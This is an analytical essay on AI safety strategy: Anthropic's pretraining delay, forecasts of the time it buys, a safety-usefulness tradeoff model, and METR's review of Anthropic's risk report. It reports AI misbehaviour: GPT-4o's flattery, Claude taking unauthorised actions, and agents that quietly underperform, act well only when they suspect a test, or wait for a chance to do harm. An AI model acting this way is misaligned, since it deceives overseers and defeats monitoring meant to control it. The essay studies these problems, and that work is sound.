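In the 2025 post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy a system until someone has solved it. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so they may deploy the system anyway. Dai concludes that work on legible problems could have little or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, because solving one removes an obstacle to deployment and so brings powerful AI forward, leaving less time for the illegible problems. Dai would rather people work on illegible problems or on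 making them legible.

On the Thursday, the evidence of GPT-4o's flattery was a few testers' unease. By the Sunday, release had made the problem obvious, and the damage was limited to a bad weekend. Relying on release to expose problems is not safe with a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm, because the first clear evidence might come too late.

The case also suggests a limit to Dai's argument. Solving a problem speeds up deployment only if the company would otherwise have waited. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but released the update without testing for it, so a good method for preventing flattery would hardly have sped up the release. Dai's argument is stronger for failures that do delay a product, such as an agent that deletes its customers' files.

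### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic says it delayed its next model before any problem had arisen with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully people build it. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts responsible practices and competition leads other companies to copy them. For example, he said that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

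*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of the delay. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided they needed a higher standard of alignment and security. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and make its parameters harder to steal. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

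Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

Under the other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described this as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

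Delaying pretraining does not hold capability fixed, because a model can still gain a great deal from reinforcement learning. The delay therefore may not contradict Cotra's expectation that a company would scale up first, although it appears to. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the announcement was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its computing power on post-training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the company was also making other sacrifices, including the transfers of staff. These are better evidence that Anthropic was giving something up, because a company between two pretraining runs would still want its capabilities researchers working on capabilities.

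Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The share price then dipped below the initial $83, as Parekh (2026) noted in a newsletter, but on the day Amodei published his essay it rose by 15.9% and closed at $106.45. This is weak evidence that safety is profitable, because traders may have been responding to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some of the work also has an obvious commercial purpose. Anthropic would want to protect its models' parameters even if it cared nothing about catastrophe, because they are among the most valuable things it owns.

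### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would postpone later milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
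| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its research continues. A waiting period affects the research itself. The estimates assume that the waiting period applies repeatedly as AI takes over more of the work, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

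Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support it. They explain that a company would continue its research with the best model it already had in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be needed. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days if all research stopped during every wait, and much less if research continued with the previous model.

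Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose customers and prestige by releasing a model six weeks late even if the delay hardly changes when someone builds a dangerous one. Amodei has also written that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, none of his measures would add nearly that much time.

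### The case that Anthropic is still racing

Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compared Amodei's plans to slowing down to 50. He thinks the car has to stop, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he decided that 50 had been too generous and that 85 would have been more accurate.

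Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy as well as the speed. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that other companies follow it in both races. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company not in the lead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason for Anthropic to hold back.

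Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. In February 2026, it weakened a promise to stop developing new models if they outpaced its safety measures, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). But it also held back its Mythos model for four months, one of the decisions Amodei cited when defending the company in October, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

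Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post quantified the argument by supposing that rapid development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and 60% if anyone else in the race does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone. This argument assumes that both probabilities are fixed. If Anthropic's presence at the front makes everyone hurry, its own chance of success may be well below 80%, and a rival's chance might be above 60% in a slower race. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate, so he thinks that getting other companies to copy it is not worth speeding up the race.

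### What a company buys with its safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes such decisions more generally. It assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and will choose the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can then either persuade the developer to give up more usefulness or make safety measures that reduce usefulness less.

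Suppose a developer will give up 6% of a system's usefulness and has three measures to choose from, with these invented costs and benefits:

| Measure | Usefulness given up | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents | 2% | 10% |
| Honesty training | 4% | 12% |
| Outside audits | 3% | 6% |

Monitoring removes the most risk per unit of cost, followed by honesty training. Together they use up the whole budget and remove 22% of the risk. If researchers cut the cost of honesty training to 1%, the developer can also afford the audits and removes 28%. Without the research, it could have reached the same 28% by raising its budget to 9%. The best argument for alignment research that companies find convenient is that a method nobody would pay for at its old price can reduce risk once it is cheap.

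The model works well for a developer that shares the researchers' worries but has to keep up with a competitor, which is roughly how Amodei describes Anthropic. It also works when a company will make concessions up to some limit and the people asking for them, such as valuable employees who might otherwise quit, choose their requests well. Oddly, making such a developer more capable can lead it to spend more on safety, because it has less to lose by slowing down. Redwood adds that this effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances spread to rivals.

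The model fails when a company is trying to satisfy people who have different ideas about what is safe. If the public in the example asks only for audits, and the company does only what the public asks, it removes 6% of the risk, and making honesty training cheaper does not change that. Redwood expects both situations to arise and advises people to consider a demand's cost and also whether outsiders can understand the demand and check that a company has met it.

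Judged by time alone, Anthropic's delay looks like a poor use of safety resources, because the company gives up six weeks to gain two or three days. The 14-day wait would gain several times as much if Anthropic kept to it. The case for the delay therefore depends on what the company achieves in security and alignment during those weeks, which is what Amodei said they were for.

Researchers respond to incentives as well. A method that makes a model both safer and more useful doesn't have to compete for a safety budget. The company will probably adopt it, give its inventors more computing power and let them try it on the best models. These benefits are a good reason to look for such methods, but they also draw researchers towards problems like GPT-4o's flattery, which the company would have had to fix anyway. If a method makes the product much better, it may also attract investment in larger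 models, as ChatGPT did. Redwood's essay describes a related bias. Its author found it a healthy discipline to think as a company does, but worries that the habit led to too much thought about what people with little influence can achieve and too little about how to bring about major changes.

### Whether companies now need the hard problems solved

Part of Cotra's contrast may be out of date. In 2021, a company could choose products whose quality its staff or customers could judge. The most valuable products now include agents that work for hours on large programs and produce more than anyone can check line by line. A company selling them needs ways to supervise work that people can't easily evaluate, which is close to the problem Cotra wanted researchers to practise on. On this view, customers have created the demand for this research, so there is no longer much need for donors or idealists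 to do it.

Anthropic's response to failures of its own agents in 2026 supports this. After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some of its training environments until it had added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers meant to contain the agents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy while product teams stopped work on new features, which companies are usually reluctant to do.

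But these failures were already visible, which makes them legible in Dai's sense. A developer has an urgent reason to act when its agent breaks into another company's computers, but has no such reason when the agent does slightly worse work on some tasks without saying so, or behaves well only because it suspects a test, until somebody finds out. Commercial demand should produce oversight good enough to prevent most failures that customers eventually discover, but is less likely to produce oversight that would catch a model deliberately waiting for an opportunity.

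Even a well-informed company also has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. It loses customers if its agents are unreliable, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Competition weakens the incentive further. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluation group METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that the cost of falling behind leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone and asks the American government to support international tools for slowing down together. This pressure explains how Amodei can ask for a law that would make Anthropic wait 60 to 90 days while volunteering for only 14, since the law would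 make its competitors wait too.

### What METR could not confirm

Amodei's delay is meant to improve alignment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a review of the dangers of its existing models published in August 2026, shows how much there is to improve. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment that would affect their behaviour everywhere. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, as ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

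In October, three members of METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

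The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They found no good evidence that alignment training had worked well enough to keep a much more capable model safe, but they did not find that the models were dangerously misaligned. The report lists some reasons why such evidence is hard to get. A model may recognise tests more often than its developers believe, and its abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as it gets larger.

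Limited ability is a safeguard, but Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration came from AI assistance. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

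METR had far better access to Anthropic for its work on the acceleration, including staff interviews and a great deal of private data. Readers of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up their own work.
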